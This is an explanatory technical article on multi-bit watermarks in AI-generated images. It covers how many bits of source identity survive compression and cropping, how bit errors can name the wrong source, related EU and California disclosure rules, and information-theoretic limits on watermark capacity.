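# Multi-bit watermarks in AI-generated images: how many bits of source identity survive distortion, and how often the wrong source is named

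## What a multi-bit watermark is and how it can name the wrong source

A digital watermark is a message written into the content of an image, a recording or a film through changes too small for people to notice. In a multi-bit watermark, the message, called the payload, is a string of zeros and ones long enough to identify a source, such as the company whose model produced a picture or the account that ordered it. The watermark is meant to let someone who finds the picture run a program on it and learn where it came from.

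People compress, resize and crop pictures, and each edit can flip some of the hidden bits. Embedding the bits more strongly would help them survive, but strong watermarks are visible. So a designer has to determine how many bits a picture can carry through ordinary edits, and anyone who relies on the watermark needs to know how often flipped bits identify the wrong company or person.

### Why the mark goes into the pixels

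The obvious place to record a picture's origin is in its file, alongside the image. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes an open standard for this. Software that follows the standard attaches a cryptographically signed manifest to the file, which states who made the image and how. Changing these statements later invalidates the signature. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) caution in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, that a valid signature does not make the content true and is only as trustworthy as the signer.

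A manifest can hold far more detail than a watermark, but it is stored beside the pixels and is easily lost. A screenshot, for example, copies only what is on the screen. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) also lists uploads, file format changes and resizing as things that can destroy the metadata, and *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (Bistroń and Piotrowski, 2026) mentions re-encoding and services that strip any field they do not recognise. All of these can happen without skill or any intent to remove the metadata. OpenAI had attached C2PA metadata to its images since 2024, and in May 2026 it added a watermark in the pixels because the metadata could be lost so easily.

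The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Durable Content Credentials* describes using a watermark alongside a signed manifest. The watermark holds a short identifier and a pointer to where the manifest is stored, so the manifest can still be found after a screenshot strips it from the image. But if the identifier is read incorrectly and happens to match another entry, the lookup returns the genuine, validly signed manifest for somebody else's picture.

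### One image from embedding to decoding

*ADD for Multi-Bit Image Watermarking* (Luo and Ding, 2026) describes a user, Bob, who requests an image from a provider. The provider assigns Bob an undisclosed identifier, the payload, perhaps derived from an IP address and a timestamp. Many systems then lengthen the payload into a codeword by adding redundant bits, so that they can correct a few errors later.

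The embedder is the program that takes the cover image and the codeword and returns an image that looks the same as the cover. Luo and Ding's method, ADD, has one faint pattern of light and dark for each bit. The embedder adds the pattern if the bit is one and subtracts it if the bit is zero. In many schemes the embedder also needs a key, which *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines as a secret that determines the form and position of the hidden signal. The key is separate from the message, and only the parties who embed and verify marks should hold it. Some schemes have no key, so their security depends largely on who can get hold of the embedder and decoder.

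Bob posts the picture, and the website compresses it again as a JPEG, which saves space by discarding faint, fine detail, including part of the watermark. Later a verifier downloads the compressed copy and runs the decoder, which has to work without the cover image. For each bit, ADD's decoder multiplies the picture by the matching pattern, pixel by pixel, and adds up the results. A positive total gives a one, and a negative total gives a zero. Compression changes these totals, and if a total changes sign, the decoder gets that bit wrong. The verifier corrects as many wrong bits as the redundancy allows, then looks for the string in the provider's register.

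A system in daily use works in much the same way. Li (2026), in *Microsoft Paint and Photos Embed Server-Issued GUIDs as Invisible Watermarks*, reverse-engineered the software behind Paint's image generation. Paint sends the user's prompt to a Microsoft server for moderation, and the server returns a 128-bit identifier with the approved prompt. Paint writes this identifier into the pixels even when a model on the user's computer generates the image, and if that step fails, the user gets an error instead of an image. The embedder adds a fixed marker byte before the identifier and a one-byte checksum after it, for a total of 144 bits, and embeds each bit at least three times.

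The checksum is the sum of the identifier's bytes, modulo 256. Flipping one bit in the identifier always changes the checksum, but two flips can cancel out if one changes a zero to a one and the other changes a one to a zero at the same position in another byte. The identifier alone is not enough to identify anyone. Office Watch's *Microsoft AI Images can Carry Your Personal ID Tag* (2026) concludes that a picture could in principle be traced to an account, but this would require Microsoft's records as well as the pixels.

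### Marks with and without a message, before and after generation

Some watermarks carry no payload, so their decoder detects only whether the mark is present. The literature calls them zero-bit or, confusingly, single-bit. Such a mark can still identify a company if no other company uses it, but it cannot distinguish Bob's pictures from another customer's. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), which documents Google's image watermark, treats detecting the mark and reading its payload as separate problems.

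Methods also differ in when they add the mark. A post-hoc watermark is added to a finished image, and adding it requires no knowledge of the model that made the image. A seed-based watermark is added before the image is generated. Diffusion models, the dominant kind of image generator, start with random noise and refine it step by step into an image. The provider chooses starting noise that contains the mark, and the decoder runs the process backwards to estimate that noise from the image.

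Specialists disagree about which to prefer. Cao and colleagues argue that post-hoc marks are highly susceptible to distortion and attack because the generator plays no part in making them. Gowal and colleagues chose a post-hoc design for SynthID because one decoder can then serve every present and future Google model, and checking an image doesn't require the computationally intensive backward run. (Cao and colleagues list SynthID among the marks added during generation, but Google describes it as post-hoc.) The drawback is that a post-hoc mark always alters the picture. A seed-based mark can leave image quality unchanged, though it may reduce the variety of images the model produces.

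Robustness does not settle the matter either way. According to Bistroń and Piotrowski, the watermarks with the best reported resistance to cropping, rotation and similar distortions are patterns in the starting noise that carry no message.

### Visible change, bit errors and the share for each bit

The usual measure of how much a watermark alters an image is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR. It starts from the mean squared error (MSE): take the difference between the cover image and the marked image at every pixel, square it, and average. For pixels with 8-bit values, which run from 0 to 255,

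$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\left(\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}\right)\ \text{decibels (dB)}.$$

A PSNR of 42 dB means a mean squared error of 65,025 divided by 10<sup>4.2</sup>, or about 4.1, so pixel values typically change by about two levels out of 255. A higher PSNR means the two images are closer, and each drop of 3 dB roughly doubles the squared error.

The number of altered pixels is a poor measure of how visible a watermark is. Office Watch reports that Paint's mark changed 193,376 of the 262,144 pixels in a test image, but if each changed by only one level, the PSNR would still be above 49 dB. PSNR is also an imperfect measure, because it ignores where the changes fall, and images with little structure are harder to mark invisibly. Gowal and colleagues use it mainly to compare versions of their system. They ask people to judge whether a mark is invisible, and in internal tests they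 aim for colleagues to do little better than chance at picking out the marked copy from a pair.

The bit error rate measures damage to the message as the share of embedded bits that the decoder reads wrongly. Bit accuracy is one minus this rate. Guessing gives an error rate of 0.5, so the message is lost at 0.5 rather than at 1.

A watermark can have a low error rate per bit and still often get the full message wrong, which matters when the message identifies a source. Luo and Ding report that ADD reads 48-bit messages perfectly from unedited images and loses at most 2% of its accuracy under a wide range of edits. If bit errors were independent, a 2% error rate would leave all 48 bits correct in only 38% of images. Adding redundant bits can correct many of the other messages, but those bits must also be embedded in the image.

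A watermark can change the picture only by a limited amount, which its bits must share. In a 512-by-512 greyscale image at 42 dB, the squared changes add up to about 1.08 million. If the patterns for the different bits do not overlap or interfere, each bit's share is about 16,800 with 64 bits and about 4,200 with 256 bits. Because these are squared values, using four times as many bits halves the strength of each pattern when the patterns are spread over the same image. The weaker patterns must still survive the same JPEG compression that Bob's picture went through.

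Bistroń and Piotrowski measured something close to this on a design that divides a 256-by-256 image into square blocks and writes one bit in each. The reliability of such schemes depends on the signal per bit, which is the strength of the change multiplied by the area it covers. The blocks were 32 pixels wide with 64 bits and 2 pixels wide with 16,384 bits. On unedited images, every version had an error rate below 0.001. When the researchers reduced the strength of the mark by a quarter, the error rate rose to 0.002 with 64 bits, 0.010 with 256, 0.017 with 1,024 and 0.128 with 16,384. The longest message had the highest error rate even though its mark was the most visible before the reduction, at 36 dB compared with 39 dB for the shortest.

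Errors also occur when an edit moves the signal without removing it, because the decoder then reads each bit from the wrong place. A crop that kept 80% of the image, followed by rescaling, gave error rates of 0.18, 0.37 and 0.46 for 64, 256 and 1,024 bits. Small blocks tolerate less movement. When the researchers packed four bits into each 8-pixel block instead of one, the error rate rose only from 0.46 to 0.49, and they conclude that the cause is block size, not the number of bits. They concede that both figures were so near 0.5 that there was little room for a difference to appear. None of these versions was trained to withstand edits, so the rates are a guide to how errors grow with the message, not to how a finished product would perform.

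### Four failures

The mildest failure is a missed watermark, where the decoder does not find the watermark in an image that carries one, or finds too little of it to use. No source is wrongly blamed, but there is a risk that someone will take the failed detection as proof that the picture is a photograph. For this reason, OpenAI's public checking tool gives no definitive verdict when it finds neither metadata nor a watermark.

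In a false alarm, an image without the watermark is read as carrying one. A decoder like ADD's produces a string from any image, because every total has a sign. Another check is therefore needed to show that the string comes from a watermark, such as a separate test for the mark or a close match with a registered string.

Misattribution occurs when an image carries a genuine watermark but the decoded string matches another customer's codeword better than the true source's. Suppose the provider gives Bob the eight-bit codeword 10110010 and gives Carol 11111011, which differs in the second, fifth and eighth positions. Suppose also that the verifier names the account whose codeword agrees with the decoded string in the most positions, as *CLaW* (2026), a watermark for diffusion models, does for its registered users. An edit to Bob's image now flips those three bits one after another.

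| Flipped positions | Decoded string | Agreement with Bob | Agreement with Carol | Account named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10110010 | 8 | 5 | Bob |
| 2 | 11110010 | 7 | 6 | Bob |
| 2 and 5 | 11111010 | 6 | 7 | Carol |
| 2, 5 and 8 | 11111011 | 5 | 8 | Carol |

Two flips are enough to change the name. After three, the string matches Carol's codeword exactly, so nothing in it shows that an error occurred. This fits the general rule given by Cao and colleagues that if codewords differ in at least *d* positions, a decoder can correct up to (*d* − 1)/2 errors, rounded down. Here *d* is three, so the provider can count on correcting only one flip.

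Which bits flip matters as much as how many. There are 56 ways to flip three bits out of eight. One of them yields Carol's codeword, 15 more yield a string closer to Carol's than to Bob's, and the other 40 still lead to Bob. As a safeguard, *CLaW* accepts the best match only if the agreement reaches a set threshold. If the provider demanded agreement in all eight positions, the 15 near misses would not be matched to anyone. The exact match would still lead to Carol, and the provider would miss the mark in Bob's own picture after a single flip. This count also assumes that every combination of flips is equally likely, which may not hold for real edits. *TRACEMARK* (2026), a study of watermarks in edited images, warns that editing can produce errors that are correlated across bits.

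Unlike all of these, forgery is deliberate. An attacker copies Carol's mark from one of her pictures, or works out how to write it, and places it on an image she never made. The decoder may then read every bit correctly, in which case neither a stricter threshold nor a longer codeword helps. The key should stop the attacker. Cao and colleagues call a scheme unforgeable if nobody without the key has more than a negligible chance of producing an image that passes verification. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible for a deployed system and try to make the important attacks difficult and expensive.

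False attribution means naming the wrong source, whether through a false alarm, a misattribution or a forgery. The victim does not have to be another customer. Young and colleagues describe "reversal" attacks, which make authentic material appear synthetic or synthetic material appear authentic. For example, an AI company's watermark on a real photograph would make the photograph appear synthetic.

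## Deciding how many bits the source identity needs

A payload of *b* bits can take 2<sup>*b*</sup> values, so a designer can work out its length from the number of sources it has to tell apart. A "source" can be the company whose model made the picture, the account that requested it, or the picture itself if the provider keeps a record of who requested each one.

| What the payload holds | Bits |
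|---|---|
| The number of one of 16 providers | 4 |
| The number of one of a billion accounts | 30 |
| The number of one of 180 billion images, counted in order | 38 |
| A random identifier for each image | 64 or 128 |
| A whole signed provenance record | Thousands |

Identifying one of 16 providers takes 4 bits, while identifying one of a billion accounts takes 30. If the permitted squared change to the image is divided equally among the bits, each bit's share with 30 bits is less than a seventh of its share with 4.

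Embedding an account number also reduces privacy. All of Bob's pictures would carry the same number, so anyone with a decoder could tell that they came from one customer, even without knowing who the customer is. If each picture has its own random identifier, only someone with the provider's records can link them.

### Random identifiers and collisions

Numbering images in order needs the fewest bits, but it requires all the provider's servers to share one counter. Anyone who reads two marks can also estimate how many images the provider made in between. Random identifiers avoid both problems but risk a collision, in which two images receive the same identifier.

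Among *n* images there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and the two identifiers in any pair match with probability 1/2<sup>*b*</sup>. The expected number of colliding pairs is therefore about

$$\frac{n^2}{2 \times 2^b}.$$

A set of 180 billion images contains about 1.62 × 10<sup>22</sup> pairs. A 64-bit identifier has 1.84 × 10<sup>19</sup> possible values, so about 880 of those pairs would be expected to collide. The standard identifier format, the UUID (universally unique identifier), has 128 bits. In its random version, 6 bits are fixed to label the format and 122 are random. The expected number of collisions is then about 3 × 10<sup>−15</sup>, so there will almost certainly be none.

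Whether 880 collisions matter depends on what people use the lookup result for. The collisions affect about one image in 100 million, but for those images the lookup finds two records even when the decoder reads every bit correctly. A single provider can prevent this by checking each new identifier against its register and drawing again if it finds a match. Providers that share a format can't do this without a common register.

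The formula squares the number of images, so each doubling of the collection takes two more bits to offset. At 64 bits, it gives one colliding pair at about six billion images. The identifier needs 94 random bits to keep the chance of any collision among 180 billion images below one in a million.

Unused values also help when the decoder makes a mistake. A billion accounts numbered with 30 bits use up 93% of the possible values, so an uncorrected error will usually produce another customer's number. If the same accounts had random 64-bit numbers, only one value in 18 billion would be in use, and a misread number would almost never match another account. A verifier that picks the nearest registered number loses this protection. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2024) warn in *InvisMark*, their paper on a post-hoc watermark from Microsoft, that the usual payloads of under 100 bits raise the risk that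 bit errors will make one identifier collide with another.

### A pointer or a complete record

An identifier is only a pointer to a database. Bistroń and Piotrowski observe that a payload of a few dozen bits becomes useless once access to that database is lost. A much larger payload could hold the author, licence, processing history and a cryptographic signature, so the image would need no database.

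Embedding a full signed record of the source takes far more room than current watermarks have. Ordinary text needs eight bits per character, so a 12-letter company name takes 96 bits. A common type of elliptic-curve signature takes 512 bits. With the certificates needed to check the signature, a full record takes kilobytes, and each kilobyte is 8,000 bits. In *We Can Hide More Bits*, Petrov, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) put the capacity of the best robust methods at around 100 to 200 bits, with a PSNR above 40 dB. Their own system, Chunky Seal, embeds 1,024 bits, half of which the signature alone would fill.

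If the provider goes out of business and its database disappears, a pointer still shows that the image carries a mark, but nobody can look up the number. Anyone with the decoder could still read a self-contained record and check its signature with the signer's public key.

A pointer tolerates destroyed bits better than a record does, because it is short and the designer can use the rest of the codeword for redundancy. A record that fills the available capacity leaves no room for redundancy, and a single uncorrected error invalidates its signature even if most of the text is still legible. If the mark is unreadable, a provider with a database can still search for pictures that look similar, though Xu and colleagues caution that such matches often lack precision and need a person to verify them.

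A database also lets its owner correct a record, or restrict who sees it, after the picture has spread. The record can include a fingerprint, a short summary of what the picture looks like, so that the lookup can reject an identifier copied onto a different picture. Xu and colleagues suggest that a larger payload could carry the fingerprint itself, letting the verifier reject some mismatches without contacting the database.

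### Two designs, with 32 bits and 256 bits

InvisMark embeds 256 bits to fit a 128-bit UUID and the redundancy that protects it. One neural network computes the changes that carry the bits on a smaller copy of the image, and InvisMark then enlarges these changes and adds them to the original. A second network reads the bits. In the last stage of training, the designers repeatedly picked the two most damaging distortions and trained against them.

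The extra length reduced image quality slightly. On DIV2K, a set of 900 high-resolution images, the average PSNR was 51.4 dB with 100 bits and 47.9 dB with 256. The squared error therefore rose by a factor of about 2.2 while the number of bits rose by a factor of 2.56. By this rough calculation, the squared error per bit fell only to about seven eighths of its earlier value, so the extra bits were accommodated mostly by changing the image more.

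The redundancy helped recover complete identifiers. After JPEG compression of images from the generator DALL·E 3, the decoder read 97.7% of the bits correctly. At that rate, an unprotected 128-bit identifier would survive intact in only about 5% of images if errors were independent. With error correction, Xu and colleagues recovered the whole UUID in 92.7% of images, so about one compressed image in 14 would not lead to the right record. The 92.7% was the lowest success rate in their tests of ordinary edits. On DIV2K, the hardest edit was a crop followed by resizing, with a success rate of 95.2%.

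*Watermark Anything with Localized Messages* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that can find a marked area within an image and read a 32-bit message from it. It was designed for cases where someone pastes part of one picture into another, or uses an AI tool to replace a single object, because a mark spread over the whole image may then survive only in a small area.

For each pixel, the extractor produces a score for whether the pixel is marked and a reading of all 32 bits. The system recovers a single message by averaging the readings of the pixels whose score passes a threshold. When there are several messages, it groups pixels with similar readings, and the number of messages does not have to be specified in advance. The researchers first trained the system to read messages from randomly masked areas, with little concern for visibility, and then trained it again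 to make the mark less visible and to handle several messages.

Sander and colleagues' system reads separate 32-bit messages, with less than one bit of error, from areas no larger than 10% of a 256-by-256 image. Ten percent of that image is about 6,550 pixels, or 205 for each bit. In another test, they hid five messages in one image, each in a tenth of its area. After they flipped the image and adjusted its contrast, the system read more than 95% of the 160 bits correctly.

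An average of almost one error in 32 bits would be a serious problem for an identifier with no redundancy. Thirty-two bits give 4.3 billion values, and numbering a billion accounts would use nearly a quarter of them. Random identifiers for images would work less well, because the formula gives one colliding pair at only about 93,000 images. The design suits a smaller job that Sander and colleagues mention, showing that several AI tools contributed to one picture. A tool's number might need eight bits, leaving 24 for redundancy.

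Some designs also use part of the message to show that a mark is present, as Microsoft Paint's watermark does with a fixed byte. If the decoder produced random bits from unmarked images, eight fixed bits would match by chance once in 256 images, and 20 about once in a million. Sander and colleagues point out that decoded zeros and ones are not equally likely and that the bits are not independent. The actual rate of chance matches may therefore be quite different. Their system has a separate detection score, so all 32 bits remain available for the message.

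### What the EU and California require

Legal requirements set a minimum for the payload. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated images in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as artificial. The European Commission has confirmed that its voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July.

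Under the Code, an image that can circulate online normally needs both an imperceptible watermark and signed metadata recording whether it is AI-generated or manipulated. The watermark must identify the image as AI-made, but the Code sets no minimum payload. Signatories must also offer a detector that shows whether an image came from their own system. A zero-bit mark can meet that requirement if only one provider uses it. The Code encourages but does not require signatories to record the company, the AI system and the time of creation.

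Someone who finds a picture may still not know which company's detector to try. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, notes that fact-checkers currently have to upload images to each provider's system by hand. The Code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. One solution it permits is a "signpost" in the content that anyone can read to find out which detector to use. Eight bits could number all 190 signatories. However, a signpost in the pixels and the main watermark would have to fit within the same limit on changes to the image, and the Code rules out solutions that make other watermarks less robust.

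The Code also deals with companies that close. A signatory that shuts down its own detector without a replacement must make it available to the market surveillance authorities so that they can still check older images. The measure does not mention any database behind the detector, so an authority could recover an identifier and have nowhere to look it up.

California requires more detail. Its AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, and the state amended it on 30 September through a bill called SB 1000. The enacted text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, requires a hidden disclosure in AI-generated or altered images, as far as this is technically feasible. The disclosure must convey:

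- the provider's name
- the name and version of the AI system
- the time and date of creation or alteration
- a unique identifier
- whether the system created or altered the content.

Most of this list was already in the original act, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026). The amendment added the distinction between created and altered content. From 2029, the disclosure must also show whether the system is primarily assistive technology. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that the amended act took effect immediately and no longer applies only to systems with more than a million monthly users.

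The statute requires the disclosure to be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, which is hard to achieve with metadata alone, but it does not prescribe a watermark. A provider may convey the information "directly or through a link to a permanent internet website", so a pointer is acceptable if the website lasts.

A watermark can carry the facts directly in fewer than 100 bits, rather than thousands, if the provider replaces names with code numbers. Sixteen bits could number 65,536 providers, and another 16 could number each provider's systems and versions. Recording the time to the nearest second over a span of 136 years takes 32 bits. Two more bits could record whether the system created or altered the image and whether the system is assistive technology, for a total of 66. Adding a 20-bit counter, enough for a million images per provider each second, would make every value unique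 and bring the payload to 86 bits, which is shorter than a UUID.

A verifier would need a table of codes to interpret these numbers, but anyone could keep a copy of the table, unlike a private database. However, a court might not accept that a code number directly conveys a company's name. The payload also has no room for a signature, so someone who learned to write the mark could enter any provider and date.

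Neither the Code nor the California act requires the mark to identify the user, and both restrict what providers may do with such information. In California, the free tool that providers must offer for reading disclosures may not display personal information found in an image unless the person has expressly consented, after being warned that the information cannot be retracted from copies already in circulation. The EU Code advises signatories to leave privacy-sensitive information out of the metadata unless it is strictly necessary or the user requests it. The Code makes logging optional. It requires detectors to report any additional information in the watermark, which is a reason to keep account numbers out of the payload. A random identifier for each image appears to meet California's requirement for a unique identifier and reveals nothing about the user to someone without the provider's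 records.

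## Calculating how many bits an image can carry

The capacity of an image is the largest number of bits that a decoder can recover reliably, given a limit on visible change and a stated distortion. Petrov and colleagues put the best existing robust methods at 100 to 200 bits. The upper limit that information theory sets for any method is much higher. For a small colour image it is thousands of bits or more, depending on the distortion assumed in the calculation.

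### Using knowledge of the cover image

The embedder sees the cover image and the decoder does not. If a pixel arrives with the value 137, the decoder can't tell how much of that is picture and how much is watermark. Gel'fand and Pinsker solved the general form of this problem in 1980, for a sender who knows in advance what will interfere with the signal and a receiver who doesn't. In watermarking, the interference is the cover. Their formula for the capacity is

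$$C = \max\,[\,I(U;Y) - I(U;S)\,].$$

Here *S* is the cover and *Y* is the image that reaches the decoder after any distortion. The mutual information *I*(*A*;*B*) is the average number of bits that knowing *B* reveals about *A*. The embedder chooses an auxiliary signal, *U*, to suit both the message and the cover, and makes the marked image, *X*, from it. The maximum is over all ways of choosing *U* and *X* that keep changes to the cover within the permitted limit.

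A toy scheme shows what *U* does. The embedder moves a pixel to the nearest even value to write a zero and to the nearest odd value to write a one. A pixel of 137 becomes 136 or 138 for a zero and stays at 137 for a one. The decoder only checks whether the value is even or odd, so it doesn't need the original 137. Many values stand for the same bit, and the embedder picks one close to the cover.

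The general proof does this with whole sequences of pixel values. As *Learning to Write on Dirty Paper* (2025) explains, the designer draws 2<sup>*nI*(*U*;*Y*)</sup> random sequences for an image of *n* values, about as many as the decoder can tell apart after the distortion, and divides them into bins, one for each message. To send a message, the embedder searches its bin for a sequence that fits the cover. A random sequence fits with a probability of about 2<sup>−*nI*(*U*;*S*)</sup>, so each bin needs about 2<sup>*nI*(*U*;*S*)</sup> sequences. Dividing the total number of sequences by the number in each bin gives the number of messages. The decoder can therefore read about *I*(*U*;*Y*) bits per value, of which *I*(*U*;*S*) are used to match the cover.

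In 1983 Costa worked out the case in which the noise is Gaussian, meaning that it follows the bell curve. Costa compared it to writing on dirty paper, where the writer can see the dirt but the reader can't tell dirt from ink. The decoder receives *Y* = *S* + *W* + *Z*, where *W* is the embedder's change, with mean square *D*<sub>1</sub>, and *Z* is noise with mean square *D*<sub>2</sub>. A decoder that had the cover could subtract it, which would leave an ordinary noisy channel with a capacity of

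$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{D_1}{D_2}\right)\ \text{bits per value}.$$

Costa showed that the capacity is exactly the same when the decoder doesn't have the cover. *The Gaussian Watermarking Game* (Cohen and Lapidoth, 2002) gives a short proof. Let the embedder choose a Gaussian *W* independent of the cover *S*, and set *U* = *W* + α*S*, with α = *D*<sub>1</sub>/(*D*<sub>1</sub> + *D*<sub>2</sub>). Here *h* denotes entropy, the measure of uncertainty used to define mutual information.

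- Once *S* is known, only *W* is uncertain, so *I*(*U*;*S*) = *h*(*U*) − *h*(*W*).
- Subtracting α*Y* from *U* leaves *W* − α(*W* + *Z*), in which the cover has cancelled. For this value of α, the remainder is independent of *W* + *Z* and of *Y*. Hence *I*(*U*;*Y*) = *h*(*U*) − *h*(*W* | *W* + *Z*).
- The difference is *h*(*W*) − *h*(*W* | *W* + *Z*), which is the capacity of the channel without any cover.

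Cohen and Lapidoth extend the result to non-Gaussian covers, provided that the cover has limited power and its statistics stabilize over a long sequence, and that the noise is Gaussian and independent of the image.

### A small colour image with random noise

An image of 256 by 256 pixels with three colour channels has 196,608 values. A watermark at 42 dB has a mean squared change of about 4.1. Suppose that the picture then picks up independent noise at 30 dB, which has a mean square of about 65. The capacity is

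$$196{,}608 \times \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{4.1}{65}\right) \approx 8{,}700\ \text{bits}.$$

Each payload bit has about 23 colour values to itself. The same watermark gives very different answers for other amounts of noise:

| PSNR of the noise | Typical change to a value | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 42 dB | 2 levels | 98,300 |
| 36 dB | 4 levels | 31,800 |
| 30 dB | 8 levels | 8,700 |
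| 24 dB | 16 levels | 2,200 |
| 20 dB | 26 levels | 890 |

When the noise is much stronger than the mark, capacity is nearly proportional to *D*<sub>1</sub>/*D*<sub>2</sub>, so making the mark 3 dB fainter halves the capacity. A 256-bit payload would reach that limit only if the noise were at about 15 dB, which typically shifts each value by 48 levels and would ruin the picture.

Costa's result matters a great deal here. Suppose the pixel values of the cover have a standard deviation of 50 levels, and a simple decoder treats the cover as more noise. The noise term grows from 65 to 2,565 and the capacity falls to about 230 bits. (A decoder that first filtered out the smooth parts of the picture would do better.)

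Multiplying by 196,608 assumes that the noise affects every value independently and with equal strength, including the three colour values of a single pixel. For additive noise of a given strength, this assumption gives the lowest capacity, because if the noise were correlated and the designer knew the pattern, more of the mark could go where the noise is weak. The calculation overestimates capacity for edits that are not additive noise, such as a crop. Codes also approach capacity only over very long sequences, so a real code in a single small image would have to stay somewhat below it.

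Designers often have a measured bit error rate and no noise level. *Secure Seed-Based Multi-bit Watermarking for Diffusion Models from First Principles* (2026) uses a version of the formula for that situation. If a decoder gets each embedded bit wrong with probability *p*, each embedded bit can carry at most

$$1 - h_2(p), \qquad h_2(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of payload, assuming independent errors. This is one bit when *p* is zero and nothing when *p* is 0.5. In the example, suppose the embedder raises or lowers every value by two levels, and a decoder that has the cover notes only whether each value went up or down. It would be wrong 40% of the time. Each value would still carry 0.029 bits, or about 5,600 bits over the whole image. The other 3,100 bits are lost because this decoder ignores how far each value moved.

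A high error rate is therefore no proof that a codeword is too long. *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images* (2026) calculates the probability of reading a bit correctly as

$$\Phi\!\left(\alpha\,\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\sqrt{\frac{L}{M}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve, ρ measures how closely the signal the decoder extracts resembles the one embedded, α is the share of the embedding strength given to the watermark, *L* is the length of the signal and *M* is the number of embedded bits. Using four times as many bits halves the expression in brackets. If that takes it from 3 to 1.5, the error rate rises from one bit in 740 to one in 15, yet the capacity grows 2.6 times. The payload can grow only if the extra bits go mostly into error correction.

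### When an attacker chooses the damage

Cohen and Lapidoth, and separately Moulin and O'Sullivan in *Information-theoretic analysis of information hiding* (2003), treat watermarking as a game between someone who hides a message and someone who, unlike random noise, is trying to erase it. In Cohen and Lapidoth's version, the embedder has the cover, the message and a secret key, and may change the cover by a mean square of at most *D*<sub>1</sub>. The attacker knows how the embedder and decoder work but not the key, the cover or the message, and may alter the marked image in any way that changes it by at most *D*<sub>2</sub>. The decoder has the key and the damaged image, but no information about the attack. A payload is within capacity only if the chance of an error shrinks to zero as images get larger, whichever attack is used.

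Moulin and O'Sullivan assumed more. *Game-theoretic Analysis to Content-adaptive Reversible Watermarking* (2019) points out that their decoder knows the attack's statistics and that the attack must treat pixels, or blocks of pixels, independently.

For a Gaussian cover with variance σ², Cohen and Lapidoth's capacity per value is

$$C = \max_A\ \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left[1 + \left(D_1 - \frac{(A-\sigma^2-D_1)^2}{4\sigma^2}\right)\!\left(\frac{1}{D_2} - \frac{1}{A}\right)\right].$$

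*A* is the mean square of the marked image, measured from its average brightness. The embedder can adjust *A* by slightly amplifying or damping the cover, which uses up some of the permitted change. The first bracket is the permitted change left for the message. The formula applies when *D*<sub>2</sub> is less than *A*, so the attacker is too weak to blank out the picture. Again, a decoder that has the cover can do no better than one that lacks it.

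The best attack multiplies the image by 1 − *D*<sub>2</sub>/*A*, which moves every value slightly towards the average, and then adds a little less noise than *D*<sub>2</sub> would otherwise allow. Optimal lossy compression does the same thing to a Gaussian signal. If the cover has a standard deviation of 50 levels, the attack reduces the capacity in the example from about 8,700 bits to about 8,500. An intelligent attacker who must stay within 30 dB therefore removes hardly more capacity than random noise does. The amount of damage the attacker is willing to do matters more. At about 14 dB, the attacker can replace the whole picture with flat grey, which reduces the capacity to zero.

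Moulin and O'Sullivan's early results fixed *A* at σ² + *D*<sub>1</sub>, which is not quite the best choice. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding in Semantic Communication* (2026) credits Cohen and Lapidoth with the correction. In the example, the correction changes the result by less than one bit for the entire image, but it matters more when the attacker can distort the image by an amount comparable to its own variation.

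The distortion limits must hold for every image. Cohen and Lapidoth prove that the capacity is zero if they hold only on average, because an attacker can concentrate all the allowed distortion on a few images. If the average limit is 65 and erasing an image takes a distortion of about 2,500, the attacker could turn one image in 39 flat grey and leave the others unchanged. No code can then bring the error rate down to zero. A test that reports only the average PSNR of an attack can hide this kind of damage.

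A Gaussian cover is also the easiest to mark among covers with the same variance. Cohen and Lapidoth compare it with a cover whose values can take only two levels, and an attacker who rounds every value back to the nearer level. Rounding erases small changes, so the embedder has to make large changes to a few values. In a 256 by 256 greyscale image that is pure black and white, loosely like a scanned page, an embedder limited to 42 dB could push only about one pixel in 4,000 past the midpoint between black and white. Cohen and Lapidoth's limit for this attack is about 220 bits, whereas the Gaussian formula gives nearly 33,000 when the attacker and the embedder may make equal changes.

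### The objections to the classical calculation

Petrov and colleagues argue that these formulas cannot produce realistic figures for images. The mutual information depends on the probability distribution of natural images, which is unknown and changes with the colour format and compression. Pixel values are whole numbers, but the Gaussian formulas assume continuous ones. Their most serious objection is that watermarks fail mainly because of cropping, rotation and resampling, which move pixels instead of adding noise.

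The 8,700-bit figure does not depend on a model of photographs, because Costa's proof shows that the cover image does not affect capacity under independent Gaussian noise. A model is necessary when the attack depends on the image. Moulin and Mihçak (2002), in *A framework for evaluating the data-hiding capacity of image sources*, calculated capacities for three kinds of statistical image model. According to Voloshynovskiy, Koval and colleagues (2005), they treated a picture as a set of independent Gaussian channels. The results depend on how accurate the model is, and Voloshynovskiy, Koval and colleagues (2006), in *The Edge Process Model and Its Application to Information-Hiding Capacity Analysis*, proposed a different model for calculating capacity, based on the geometry of edges.

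Whole-number pixels make little difference in the example either. Rounding adds a mean squared error of about 0.08, compared with 65 from the noise.

The point about geometry is the strongest. Shifting a picture by a single pixel is unnoticeable, but it can change values next to sharp edges by a hundred levels or more. The squared change may far exceed the attacker's limit in the game, in which case a capacity calculated for 30 dB of damage doesn't apply to the shift.

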